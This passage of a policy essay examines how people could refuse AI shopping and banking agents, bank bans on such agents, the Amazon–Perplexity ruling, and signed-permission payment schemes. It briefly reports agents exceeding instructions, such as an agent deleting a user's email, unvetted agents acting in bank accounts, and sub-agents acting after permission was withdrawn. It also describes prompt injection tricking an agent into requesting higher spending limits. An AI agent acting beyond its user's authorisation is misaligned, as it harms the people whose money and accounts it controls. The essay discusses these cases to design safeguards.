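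A requirement for agents to identify themselves would even help a registry enforce a block on them. But where a person could use a website anonymously, Pattison and colleagues would let the agent show that someone had authorised it without revealing who, so a shop could not look that person up in a registry. This doesn't matter for a loan, which requires a name anyway, but it could for a small purchase.

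The case is harder when Denise changes her mind. Suppose she refuses purchases by agents in March, then tells Muse in June to buy a washing machine. Since she made both choices, a supporter of delegation could fairly ask why the older one should win. The best answer is that the shop hears about the June choice only from Muse, and can't tell whether Denise changed her mind or Muse misunderstood her. Asking her to lift the refusal first solves this problem, as long as she can do it quickly.

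If lifting a refusal takes a week and a letter, the person who made it can't use an agent for anything with a short deadline, such as a sale that ends tonight. A process that slow would defeat the right to use an agent for everyday payments. It is easier to defend for new credit, because most people apply rarely and the main danger is an impostor trying to lift the block.

A refusal that applied to everyone by default would conflict with the right much more directly. Pattison and colleagues want firms to justify blocking an agent. If the law assumed that people had refused until they said otherwise, firms could block agents without a reason, and users would have to act to change that. Many people keep default settings, so the list would soon include millions who had never thought about the question and would no longer show what people had chosen.

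Firms could also use refusals against their competitors. A marketplace might show every customer a button marked "Protect my account from AI agents" that shuts out Muse but leaves the marketplace's own shopping assistant running. Pattison and colleagues warn that platforms may use security as a pretext for this kind of exclusion. A registry could guard against it by accepting refusals only from the customer, on a page the marketplace doesn't control, and by applying any general refusal of agents to the marketplace's own agent too. The marketplace should also be barred from offering a discount for refusing.

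### What a refusal could cost the people who make it

The best evidence on cost concerns price comparison. Van Loo collects estimates of how much more people pay when prices are hard to compare or they choose badly:

| Market | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Medicare drug plans | Recipients paid roughly 30% more for prescriptions by choosing the wrong plan |
| eBay | Small changes to the search algorithm could save buyers up to 15% |
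| Mobile phone plans | Customers overpaid by 8% on average when choosing among one carrier's plans |
| Computer accessories online | Sellers who obscured shipping fees and other details could charge about 6% above the competitive price |

None of these studies tested an AI agent, so they show how much people could save, not how much an agent would save them. People whose refusal covered only accounts, contracts and payments could still get most of the larger savings. For example, Muse could find Denise the cheapest drug plan, and she could sign up for it herself.

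She would lose more on small, frequent purchases. If Muse finds the same groceries for three dollars less at another shop, she may not bother to buy them there herself. She would lose even more if shops responded to her refusal by blocking her agent from reading prices. A registry should therefore tell shops which acts she has refused, not just that she dislikes agents.

The harms to disabled people, older people and those who depend on a carer are harder to measure. Pattison and colleagues mention screen readers, which read web pages aloud to blind people, as a precedent for letting users choose their own software. They don't say how many disabled people rely on AI agents. The concerns that follow are based on how a registry would work, not on counts of people harmed.

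For someone who cannot easily type or read a long form, an agent may be the only way to shop without asking another person for help. A voluntary block leaves that option open to everyone who hasn't chosen one. But suppose a blind man blocks agents from his bank account after hearing about a scam. If the bank detects agents by watching how fast a customer types or how the cursor moves, it may mistake his screen reader or dictation software for an agent and refuse him. Lifting the block may then require a face scan he struggles to complete. The bank would need to offer him another way to prove his identity and a person he could call.

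Older people may have more reason than most to want a refusal, and more difficulty undoing it. Suppose Denise's father blocks new contracts at 80 and develops dementia at 84. Denise now runs his affairs and wants an agent to move him to a cheaper phone plan, but he can no longer lift the block. The registry would have to let her lift it under a power of attorney, the document that authorises her to act for him. A dishonest relative with the same document could also lift it, so the registry might reasonably notify a second person the father had named in advance. Warner's draft has no provision for guardians or carers, so a right to use an agent would need similar rules.

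The most worrying case is a refusal made by someone else. A controlling husband may know his wife's Social Security number, have her identity documents and be able to unlock her phone. He could register a block on new accounts in her name, and she might discover it only when she tried to open her own bank account so she could leave him. An alert to the phone number on file protects Denise from impostors, but it could also let this husband learn that his wife was trying to lift the block. She would need to be able to lift it in person, perhaps at a bank branch, and to have the alert sent somewhere he could not see it. Staff would have to check her identity carefully, because an impostor would make the same request.

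## The case for leaving the decision to banks and shops

A registry of refusals and a right to use an agent are still proposals. For now, banks and shops decide which agents to admit. In the autumn of 2026, several of the largest banks in the US and Canada chose to keep other companies' agents out. People who would leave the decision to banks and shops can argue that a bank sees far more fraud than any of its customers, often has to repair the damage, and can change its rules within days. Its rules also protect customers who have never thought about AI agents.

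### What the banks did

In late September, soon after Muse launched, a coalition of global banks warned that agents that shop for consumers could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The coalition worried that the technology was moving faster than consumer protections and industry standards.

Within one week in October, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab all said that agents supplied by other companies could not move customers' money. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Schwab was already blocking Muse dozens of times a week.

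Citi has the clearest rule. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, explains that outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts or carry out transactions in Citi's digital banking. Customers can still give certain open banking providers read-only access. The customer approves the connection and the bank shares balances and transaction records, but the provider's software cannot make payments. Budgeting apps such as Quicken already get their data this way.

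JPMorgan announced its block during its third-quarter earnings call. It is building its own tools to protect customers and will keep outside agents out of client accounts until they are ready. Bank of America described its rule more loosely, as a limit on agents' access to consumer deposits.

On 22 October, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that large US banks had found unvetted agents inside customers' accounts. Usually the customer had handed over their login, even though most banks' rules require customers to log in themselves. Some banks had also seen agents phone call centres or take steps that did not seem to come from the customer. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents from its platforms.

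Wells Fargo's position is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* lists it among the banks blocking agents, citing Axios, but Mills wrote only that it was among the banks "racing to contain agent risks".

The Canadian banks followed within days. On 27 October, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) told customers that it would block third-party personal agents from online banking, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). The next day, BMO said that it does not let agents use its digital properties or execute transactions. BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) carries both banks' statements, and MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reports that CIBC and TD are blocking agents too.

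The rules differ in what they cover:

| Bank | What outside agents may not do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | Log in to customer accounts or make transactions there | Read-only access through certain open banking providers |
| JPMorgan Chase | Enter client accounts or move money | Authorised connectors can read balances |
| Bank of America | Move money on their own | Authorised connectors can read balances |
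| Morgan Stanley | Use its platforms | Unclear |
| Wells Fargo | Unclear | Unclear |
| RBC | Directly use anything behind a login, even to read a balance | Public pages |
| BMO | Use its digital properties or make transactions | Unclear |

According to Mills, most US banks have allowed read-only access or are moving towards it, so the American rules mainly stop agents from acting. RBC's rule also stops them from viewing accounts, because it bars them from logging in.

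### The banks' reasons

RBC told customers it was blocking AI agents because of fraud and consumer harm. According to 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, two senior executives wrote in an internal memo that agents could create unacceptable risks for clients by acting beyond what the customer expected, and could expose the bank to legal liability. The bank had carried out a full security review first, and it acknowledged that the block would disappoint the small share of clients who use these tools.

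Sharing a password with an agent is a problem even if the agent behaves perfectly. Once software also has the password, entering it correctly is weaker evidence that the customer is present. The company behind the agent may also store customers' passwords, so a breach there could expose accounts at many banks. A spokesperson for Chase told Axios that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* (Collins, 2026) reports that Bank of America has given its customers similar advice.

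Bank of America is also concerned that nobody has settled who is liable for a payment that an AI agent authorises. It says it will keep its restriction while it develops protocols to answer this, and it is working with the companies that make agents. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reports that some banks have since taken a harder line, telling customers they must bear any loss themselves if an agent makes a mistake or is hacked, though this does not settle who is legally liable.

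Bank of America also thinks a human should approve money leaving an account. This is less restrictive than a ban, because an agent could still prepare a transfer for the customer to confirm. Muse already asks its user to approve purchases, but in Meta's chat, where the bank cannot see who tapped the button. If the bank asked in its own app, it would have its own evidence of the customer's consent. This rule would be sensible for large transfers but tedious for small payments such as a $12 phone bill.

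The better evidence that agents exceed their instructions comes from outside banking, such as Yue's deleted emails and Anthropic's own incident report. Within banking, Mills's sources are anonymous, and they mostly describe customers sharing logins, a real but undramatic breach of the rules. JPMorgan warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands, while Morgan Stanley said it had not seen any on its platforms. Many banks also cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, so an action that looks independent may be one the customer asked for in a chat the bank never saw.

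Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and that officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises software to make transactions.

### Idle deposits

Another, less flattering explanation is that banks profit from money their customers never get around to moving. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest. Albu summarises a report in which the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that AI assistants could automatically move households' spare cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. If Denise keeps $8,000 in an average checking account, she earns $8 a year, compared with $264 at 3.3%.

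JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, or 16% of their liabilities. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. That is a worst case, since a sensible agent would leave many people enough in checking to pay next week's bills. Even a fifth of that cost would be more than $9 billion a year.

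A large incentive does not prove a motive, but according to Albu, US lenders have themselves told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more. A senior partner at the consulting firm Simon-Kucher said banks would need to give customers reasons to keep their savings where they are, such as loyalty programmes linked to borrowing rates.

JPMorgan is keeping other companies' agents out while it builds its own cash sweep, a tool that moves spare money automatically. The bank may simply trust software it has tested itself. But a customer who can use only the bank's sweep depends on the bank to suggest a rival's savings account, which the bank has little reason to do.

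The banks can fairly reply that they use cheap deposits to fund loans, so suddenly losing those deposits could affect borrowers and the wider financial system as well as shareholders. They can also point out that the read-only access most US banks allow would let an agent tell Denise how much interest she is missing, and she could then move the money herself in a few minutes.

Both explanations predict what has happened so far, since an agent that can't move money can't steal it or take it to a competitor. Later decisions should make it easier to distinguish between them. Suppose the banks and agent companies agree on who pays for mistakes, and a bank can ask for a fingerprint in its own app before each transfer. If the bank still let agents pay bills but not move savings to a competitor, that policy would be hard to defend on security grounds.

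### How a bank tells an agent from its customer

A bank can block only the agents it recognises. The simplest way to recognise one is by the short piece of text that any browser or program can send to name itself when it requests a web page. An agent can give its own name there, but it can also give a false one, and many agents use an ordinary browser, which sends the browser's name.

Signed web requests are more reliable. The company behind the agent keeps a secret cryptographic key and publishes a matching public key. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the public one. A valid signature is strong evidence that the request came from that company's agent, but showing that the customer wanted the transfer would take a signed permission for the task. A missing signature proves very little, because people's own browsers don't normally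 sign their requests either.

When an agent does not identify itself, the bank must rely on indirect signs. Fraud systems can already check which device a customer is using, where the connection comes from, how quickly they type and how they move around the site. An agent that runs in the cloud, as a Dot does, may connect from a data centre and use a device the bank has no record of. This makes the agent easier to notice, although a customer travelling with a new laptop also looks unfamiliar.

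An agent working in the customer's own browser is much harder to recognise. Suppose Denise logs in to her bank at home, passes the fingerprint check, then asks an assistant built into her browser to pay a bill. The assistant now decides where to click, but nothing else has changed. The bank has already confirmed that she is Denise, and the requests still come from her usual laptop and home connection. They also carry the same cookie, a small file the bank uses to recognise that she is logged in.

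The bank may be unable to detect an assistant that only reads. The assistant can take a screenshot of a page Denise has already opened and send it to the assistant's maker without sending anything new to the bank. Once the assistant starts to click and type, the bank can examine its behaviour, but unusually fast or regular typing could also come from a password manager.

None of the banks appears to have published how often its detection is wrong. Schwab's figure of "dozens of times a week" includes only the attempts it caught. More than 3 million people were using Muse every week, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell whether few of them tried it at Schwab or Schwab missed many of those who did.

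An example with invented numbers shows why the error rate matters. Suppose a bank handles 10 million logins a day, 1% of them by agents, and its detector catches 90% of the agents while wrongly flagging 1% of the humans. It will catch 90,000 agent logins and miss 10,000. It will also flag 99,000 human logins, so more than half of the logins it refuses will be human. The bank could instead send a confirmation request in its app to everyone it flags, but then an agent's user could tap "yes" and let the agent in. That would satisfy a rule that a human must approve each payment, but it would not enforce a ban on agents.

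One bank executive told Axios that it is hard to tell one agent from another, or an agent the customer authorised from one that has broken in. A bank that bans all outside agents doesn't have to work out whether the customer gave permission, though it still has to detect that an agent is there.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Shops also claim the right to decide who may use their sites, and Amazon has gone to court over it. It sued Perplexity, whose browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a customer who has an account there. Amazon complained that Comet did not disclose when the assistant was shopping and that it sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Perplexity called Amazon's reading of the law an "alarming expansion".

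Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, threw out that order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026).

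The federal law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is a tool, so they had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer was using it to access Amazon. Their answer depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The customer's own computer requests the page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court concluded that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

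Amazon had relied on an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the same court found a company liable for continuing to use Facebook with users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges did not think it settled Amazon's case, but it could matter more for other agents. A Dot, for example, contacts the shop from OpenAI's cloud computer rather than the customer's own. A court could decide that OpenAI, rather than the customer, is gaining access, and the August ruling leaves that possibility open.

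Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit is back in the district court and appears to have no final judgment as of December 2026.

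Pattison and colleagues predicted that courts would require permission from both the user and the platform. The ruling weakens that prediction, at least where the agent runs on the user's own machine. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". But the court did not give customers a right to use an agent on Amazon's site, so Amazon may still forbid agents in its terms of service. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that companies will rely more on such terms.

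This shifts the dispute towards the customer. If the customer is the one using Amazon's computers, the customer is also breaking Amazon's rules, and the obvious penalty is to close their account. Someone who has bought books and films there for 15 years might not risk that to save a few dollars. A shop can therefore keep many agents away without detecting them, as long as it can make their users worry about losing their accounts.

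### What this leaves the customer

With these bans, the institution blocks outside agents by default for everyone. Denise may not know that her bank has such a rule, but if the bank recognises Muse trying to transfer her savings, it refuses. She doesn't have to register or prove her identity to anyone. This is a considerable advantage over a registry, which protects only the people who sign up.

However, this protection has large gaps, because most of these rules concern accounts that customers already have. RBC's rule, for example, applies only behind a login. If someone has an agent use Denise's Social Security number to apply for credit cards at thirty lenders, the agent fills in public application forms, which a ban on agents in online banking doesn't cover. Banks may well have other checks on new applicants.

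A ban on logging in to Denise's bank might not stop Muse from buying the washing machine either, since Muse can pay without opening the bank's website. Each firm's rule also applies only to that firm. Amazon blocks Muse while Shopify allows it, so what an agent can do in Denise's name depends on where it shops.

Customers who want an agent also lose out when their bank bars agents. Forster (2026) notes in *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking* that agents could save people money, although both banks and customers have reason to be cautious. PYMNTS found that 37% of heavy AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances. A Citi customer who wants an agent to pay the bills can only change banks, and the next bank may have the same rule. Competition protects customers poorly when the largest firms all make the same choice within a few weeks.

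A bank could instead keep outside agents blocked by default, as they are now, and let each customer separately allow them to read account information, pay bills or move savings. This would not require better detection than a ban, because a bank that enforces a ban already has to recognise agents. The hard part would be agreeing who pays when an agent the customer has allowed makes an expensive mistake.

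No bank or card issuer appears to offer a switch for blocking AI agents as of December 2026. Many banking apps let customers freeze a card or turn off online purchases, and India's central bank has required card issuers since 2020 to let customers switch online payments on and off. But these controls block the customer's own online purchases as well as an agent's.

A personal refusal would add little while a bank blocks every outside agent, but it would matter more once the bank changes that policy. Bank of America has presented its restriction as temporary until it works out the rules on liability, and JPMorgan has presented its own as temporary until its tools are ready. Several bank executives told Axios they know customers will want agents and they need to find a middle ground. When Denise's bank starts letting agents in, she could lose a protection she never knew she had, unless the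 bank asks her first or has her refusal on record.

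## The case for signed permission for each task

A bank that starts accepting agents could require each one to prove that the customer has allowed its next action. The proof would be a signed permission, a cryptographically signed record of what the agent may do, for whom, up to what amount and until when. If every bank and shop refused to act for an agent without one, nobody would need a list of refusals. Denise could refuse every agent by signing nothing, and so could her father, who may never have heard of Muse.

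Under this rule, no agent could act in a person's name unless that person had signed a permission for the task. The work would fall to people who want to use agents, and those who don't would not have to join a registry. Andrew Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he argues that agents need human authorisation and limits that others can verify cryptographically.

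Signed limits also don't depend on the agent obeying them. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes Google's scheme for agent purchases, treats every agent as a potential attacker. It assumes nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in an email tricks an AI model into following a stranger's instructions. A tricked agent may still pick a bad product, but the shop and the wallet should reject anything outside the limits. When OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction and began deleting her email, nothing outside the agent was checking what she had allowed.

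### One purchase, step by step

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance. Its documentation includes a sample permission for an agent to buy a pair of gold trainers while the buyer is away. Suppose the buyer is Denise.

1. Denise asks for the shoes. Her agent drafts the limits: which item, which shop, the highest price and the expiry time.
2. A screen controlled by ordinary software, not by an AI model, shows her the limits. She approves them with a fingerprint, and the software has them signed. The permission includes the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
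3. Denise puts her phone away. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a statement of the contents and price.
4. The agent completes an order for that basket and signs it with its own secret key. Short codes computed from the documents tie the order to the basket and to Denise's limits.
5. The agent sends the payment documents to the company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks the signatures and limits, then releases a payment token for this purchase.
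6. The agent sends the token and the order to the shop, which compares the basket with the limits and starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token matches the basket, and the card issuer approves or declines the payment.
8. The shop and the processor return signed receipts. Anyone settling a dispute can compare these with the permission to see what Denise allowed and what the agent bought.

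If Denise stays at her phone, she approves the final basket instead of a set of limits. A shop that is unsure what she wanted can also ask her to come back and confirm. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires ordinary code to do all the checking, even where a shop uses an AI model to talk to the agent.

The permission consists of two linked documents, one for the shop and one for the wallet and payment firms. Together, the sample documents contain these fields:

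| Field | Value in the sample |
|---|---|
| Item | One pair of SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold, women's size 9 |
| Shop | Demo Merchant |
| Amount | Up to $200 |
| Link | A code that ties the payment limits to the permission for the shoes |
| Agent | The agent's public key |
| Start | 28 April 2026, 02:12:37 UTC |
| Expiry | One hour later |
| Signer | The agent's provider |

The sample agent found the shoes for $199 and signed the payment 13 seconds after the permission began. Because the information is split between two documents, the shop need not learn that Denise would have paid $200, unless it processes its own payments.

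In this sample, the company that supplies the agent signs the limits, rather than Denise. AP2 allows two arrangements. In the first, she holds a digital credential from an issuer the shop trusts and signs the limits with her own key. In the second, the agent's provider shows her the limits, gets her approval and signs with its own key. A shop that accepts the provider's signature relies on the provider's word that she approved. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but each shop has to decide which agent companies to trust, and an impostor who opened an account with a trusted company in Denise's name could get valid signatures.

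### How the schemes differ

AP2 is still some way from use in ordinary shopping. Its code samples simulate the payment companies. Its example of a permission signed by the user relies on a digital card credential that was still a draft in June, when EMVCo (2026), the technical body that manages the chip card specifications, asked for comments on it.

Mastercard, which has a programme for agents called Agent Pay, has gone further. In March 2026 it published the code for Verifiable Intent, a permission format it developed with Google. In the project's own description, copied on Ecosyste.ms, the provider of the card credential signs a record that links the user to the card. The user then signs either a final purchase or a set of limits, using a key on their own device. If the user set limits and left, the agent signs the purchase. The user's permission lasts about 15 minutes when they are present,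 and between 24 hours and 30 days when the agent acts alone, according to an unofficial summary by Legal Context Protocol. The Paypers reports that shops can read the permission and decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

In September 2025 Mastercard said it would enable all its US cardholders for Agent Pay by that year's holiday season. By June 2026 it had enabled every Mastercard issuer in Europe at the network level, according to *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce* (van de Walle, 2026). "Enabled" means the network can handle payments made by AI agents, not that cardholders have asked for them. The article lists more than 30 banks that had completed live purchases, but the purchases were controlled tests on Mastercard's own events site.

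When Mastercard launched Agent Pay, it promised consumers "complete control over what the agent is allowed to purchase". That control applies to an agent they have chosen to use. There seems to be no setting for cardholders who want to stop any agent from ever using their card.

Visa's scheme concentrates on identifying the agent. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) explains that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and directory of agents help shops tell verified agents from other automated traffic. In July, Visa announced live purchases by agents with more than 30 European issuers and merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com. Payment Expert (2026) reports that Visa had completed only hundreds of such purchases by December 2025, but expected millions of consumers to buy through agents by the 2026 holiday season. Muse alone may have reached that figure, though purchases through Muse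 may not use Visa's protocol.

Birch, a digital identity specialist, thinks a shop can use the card networks' schemes to check that a network has registered an agent, but that the schemes on their own don't give the shop legally recognised proof, usable outside that network, of who the principal is and what they authorised.

The European digital identity wallet, an app for holding and presenting official credentials, might fill that gap. EU law requires member states to offer it to people. WE BUILD, a European project testing digital wallets, and the FIDO Alliance both see the wallet as a foundation for trusting agents, according to McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*. Under AP2, the wallet could show Denise the limits and hold her signing key. The signature would then be hers rather than the agent company's, and it would be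 backed by a government's check of her identity. Using the wallet with agents is still only a plan.

| Scheme | Who signs | Who checks | Can a cardholder refuse all agents? | How far it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user or the agent's provider, then the agent | Shop, wallet, payment processor and sometimes the card network | No such option in the specification | Samples with simulated payments |
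| Mastercard | The provider of the card credential, the user and, if the user is away, the agent | Shops and card issuers | Apparently not | European issuers enabled; live tests |
| Visa | Visa's directory vouches for the agent | Shops | Apparently not | Live purchases with more than 30 European issuers and merchants |
| European wallet | The wallet's holder would sign | Any firm that asks for proof | They could decline each request | Proposed as a foundation |

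Shops may have to support several of these protocols. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns them not to wait for one to win, because probably none will. A large retailer has the resources to check four kinds of permission, but a small one may check none.

### Withdrawing a permission

Suppose Denise signs a permission for her agent to book a hotel within the next 30 days, then cancels the trip on the third day. Under AP2, each firm checks the signatures, the limits and the expiry time, but it doesn't have to check whether she has withdrawn the permission. Instead, the agent should give her a way to manage her active permissions. This is a poor arrangement if she is withdrawing the permission because the agent has misbehaved, since she has to rely on that same agent to do it.

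The main safeguard is that each permission expires quickly. AP2 recommends the earliest expiry that still lets the agent finish, so if Denise changed her mind about the shoes, the agent's permission to buy them would last another hour at most. This works less well for repeated purchases. One example in the documentation allows a monthly payment up to 12 times.

A bank or shop could find out that a customer had withdrawn permission by checking its status before each payment. In September, EMVCo (2026) released a draft framework that would make this possible for cards. Its "Intent Services" would be a shared record of what a consumer had authorised and whether the permission was still active. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent with $300 a month for groceries. Three purchases might fit within the budget and a fourth exceed it, but a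 shop that sees only the fourth cannot know this. The same record could show that Denise had cancelled the budget.

Intent Services is voluntary, and agreement may take years. The payments consultant Eric Grover told Digital Transactions that reaching consensus among competing networks is "notoriously slow and highly political" (*EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce*, 2026).

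There is also a technical disagreement about lookups. A 2026 draft posted at the IETF, the body that sets many internet standards, requires services to be able to check, without contacting the issuer, when an agent's permission expires. This is faster and works when the issuer's computers are down, but a service that contacts nobody cannot learn that Denise has changed her mind.

A permission can remain valid after circumstances change. Another draft at the IETF points out that the limits in Verifiable Intent cover what an agent may buy and how it may pay, but not the state of the world when it acts. If a concert moves to a date Denise can't make, her agent still has permission to buy two tickets.

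Even a perfect status check would not stop work already under way. Denise's agent may have asked a travel agent's software to find the hotel, and that software may have reserved a room and queued a payment for midnight. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a withdrawal can then appear complete when it isn't. Denise's agent confirms the cancellation, its token stops working and its program closes, but the queued payment still goes through at midnight.

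A full withdrawal therefore has to do several things:

- stop anyone from issuing new tokens or permissions based on the old one
- make every firm that could still act, including the hotel and the payment company, reject anything that relies on it
- find the tasks, reservations and tokens that sub-agents already hold, and cancel them or establish that they were used in time
- account for messages in transit, since one firm can report an empty queue just before a message arrives from another
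- leave alone any work that someone else authorised, such as a booking the same travel software is making for Denise's sister.

Zhu and Wang tested a protocol for doing this. In three runs where the system only cancelled the task or stopped new permissions, an action that was already scheduled still went through. When the receiving service also blocked the old permission, it rejected the late action. All 17 tests gave the expected result, which shows that the method can work. But the tests did not involve any outside companies, so they don't show whether a bank and a hotel, for example, could make it work together.

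Some of the problem may have no technical solution. If a service provides no reliable way to query it, block an old permission or confirm that a task has ended, Zhu and Wang's protocol can only report the result as "indeterminate". Someone would have to require such services to cooperate, or stop agents from using them. The protocol also cannot undo a payment made before the barrier was in place. Whether Denise would owe the hotel for a booking made after she withdrew permission is a legal question.

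Sub-agents raise a similar problem. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that a sub-agent can carry on after the agent that gave it the task has changed its plan. An agent may also repeat a payment if it never received confirmation. Researchers have designed tokens that prevent a sub-agent from gaining more power than it was given, but these tokens still have to be withdrawn. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover passing a permission from one agent to another.

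### Firms that don't ask

None of these schemes blocks every purchase that lacks a signed permission. A shop that doesn't support AP2 can tell the agent so, and the agent may then use an ordinary checkout instead. The designers presumably expect a person to complete that checkout, but an agent that can use a browser could do it too. If the agent logs in as Denise, the shop may never ask for a permission.

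Mastercard's approach leaves another gap. In American Banker's *Mastercard accelerates AI shopping ahead of the holidays*, the payments consultant Richard Crone says Agent Pay can go live without merchants having to accept it. This makes the scheme easier to spread, but a shop that has done nothing to support it is unlikely to check what Denise signed, so the card issuer or network would have to.

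Payments are also only part of the problem. AP2 defines permissions for the checkout and the payment, and leaves others to define other types. The card networks' schemes cover card payments. None of them would stop the budgeting app from signing Denise up for two years of electricity, or stop the thief from applying for credit cards at thirty lenders.

To close these gaps, a firm would have to require a signature from everyone, including people acting for themselves. It would then not need to recognise agents. This rule is attractive for new credit, because a thief with Denise's Social Security number would fail at all thirty lenders if each required a signature from a wallet that only she controlled. The thief would have to set up a wallet in her name instead, so wallet issuers would need to check identities carefully.

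The same rule would be excessive for groceries, because it would shut out people without a suitable phone and make everyone else prove who they are to buy milk. Even for credit, it would add a step for every applicant, whereas a registry affects only those who sign up. Americans also have no digital wallet that every lender accepts, so a US lender could not adopt the rule immediately.

### The tired click

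A signature proves that someone approved a set of limits, but not that they read them. If Denise's agent asks for approval five times a week, she gets 260 requests a year. Even if she reads nine out of ten properly, she signs 26 without doing so. Thieves already exploit this habit by sending login requests until the account's owner taps "yes" to make them stop.

Agents could ask for permission less often, but each approval would then have to cover more. Verifiable Intent allows permissions lasting up to 30 days, and one of AP2's examples sets a total budget of $1,000. Someone tired of requests will probably choose the widest permission on offer, and a careless tap could then cost her $1,000 instead of $30.

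The agent also drafts the limits. AP2 relies on them to contain the damage if someone tricks the agent, but a tricked agent could ask for a limit of $2,000 instead of $200. The screen that shows Denise the figure is separate from the agent and should display it accurately, but the only remaining safeguard is whether she notices the extra zero.

Signed records may then count against Denise. AP2 is designed to make proof of consent "non-repudiable", meaning the signer cannot later deny it. Suppose she had absent-mindedly signed a limit of $700 for a washing machine. The $640 machine she never meant to buy would be within her permission, and the shop, which did nothing wrong, could prove it. If the only record were an unsigned chat with Muse, she could at least dispute whether she had agreed.

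Better design could mean fewer routine requests. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which people set reusable rules that allow an action, require the agent to ask first or deny it. Denise might allow bus tickets up to $10, ask to see anything above $100 and deny all subscriptions. She would get fewer requests and might read them more carefully. A reusable "deny" is also a small advance refusal, although it binds only the agents that use her rules.

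### A permission for nothing

AP2's format already has a field for the maximum amount, so Denise could presumably refuse all purchases by signing a permission with the maximum set at $0 for every shop. Because the refusal would use the same format as a permission, firms would need little new software to read it.

It is hard to make sure a bank or shop sees a refusal, because in AP2 the agent chooses which permission to present. An agent holding one permission for $0 and another for $200 would present the $200 one, and an impostor's agent would present neither. A refusal therefore has to be recorded somewhere the bank or shop will check independently.

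The shared record that EMVCo proposes could be such a place, although the draft's published outline doesn't mention refusals. If Denise's entry were zero, her card issuer could look it up and decline any payment it knew came from an agent. EMVCo may later develop a marker for such payments, which would help with agents that declare themselves.

The record would need a rule that zero overrides every other permission until Denise lifts it. Otherwise her next careless tap would cancel her refusal. Lifting it should also take more than a tap, as with a switch at a bank. Signing nothing doesn't protect her in this way, because she can sign something at any moment.

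This could work well for payments, since the issuer already decides on each one. It would do little about new accounts, because a refusal recorded against Denise's existing card wouldn't apply to a card that a thief opens at another bank. The European wallet can identify a person rather than a card, but it presents credentials only when its holder agrees. Unless lenders required a wallet from every applicant, a thief could apply without one and the lender would never see a refusal stored there, so the lender would still need a register it could search by name.

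## Would a registered refusal bind anyone in law?

No registry of this kind exists, so no court has decided whether Denise would owe the money if a firm dealt with an AI agent acting in her name despite her registered refusal. The answer has to come from older rules on contracts and payments. Under the US rules, her refusal should help her if the firm knew about it, but may help little if it didn't. Much therefore depends on whether an entry in a public list counts as telling the firm.

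Consumer Reports would build on existing statutes rather than write new ones for agents. Bartholomew and Becher argue in The Regulatory Review that rules on advertising and disclosure assume a person is doing the shopping, so regulators should act now. Both could be right, because existing law deals much better with how software makes a contract than with how someone can stop it from making one.

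### Actual and apparent authority

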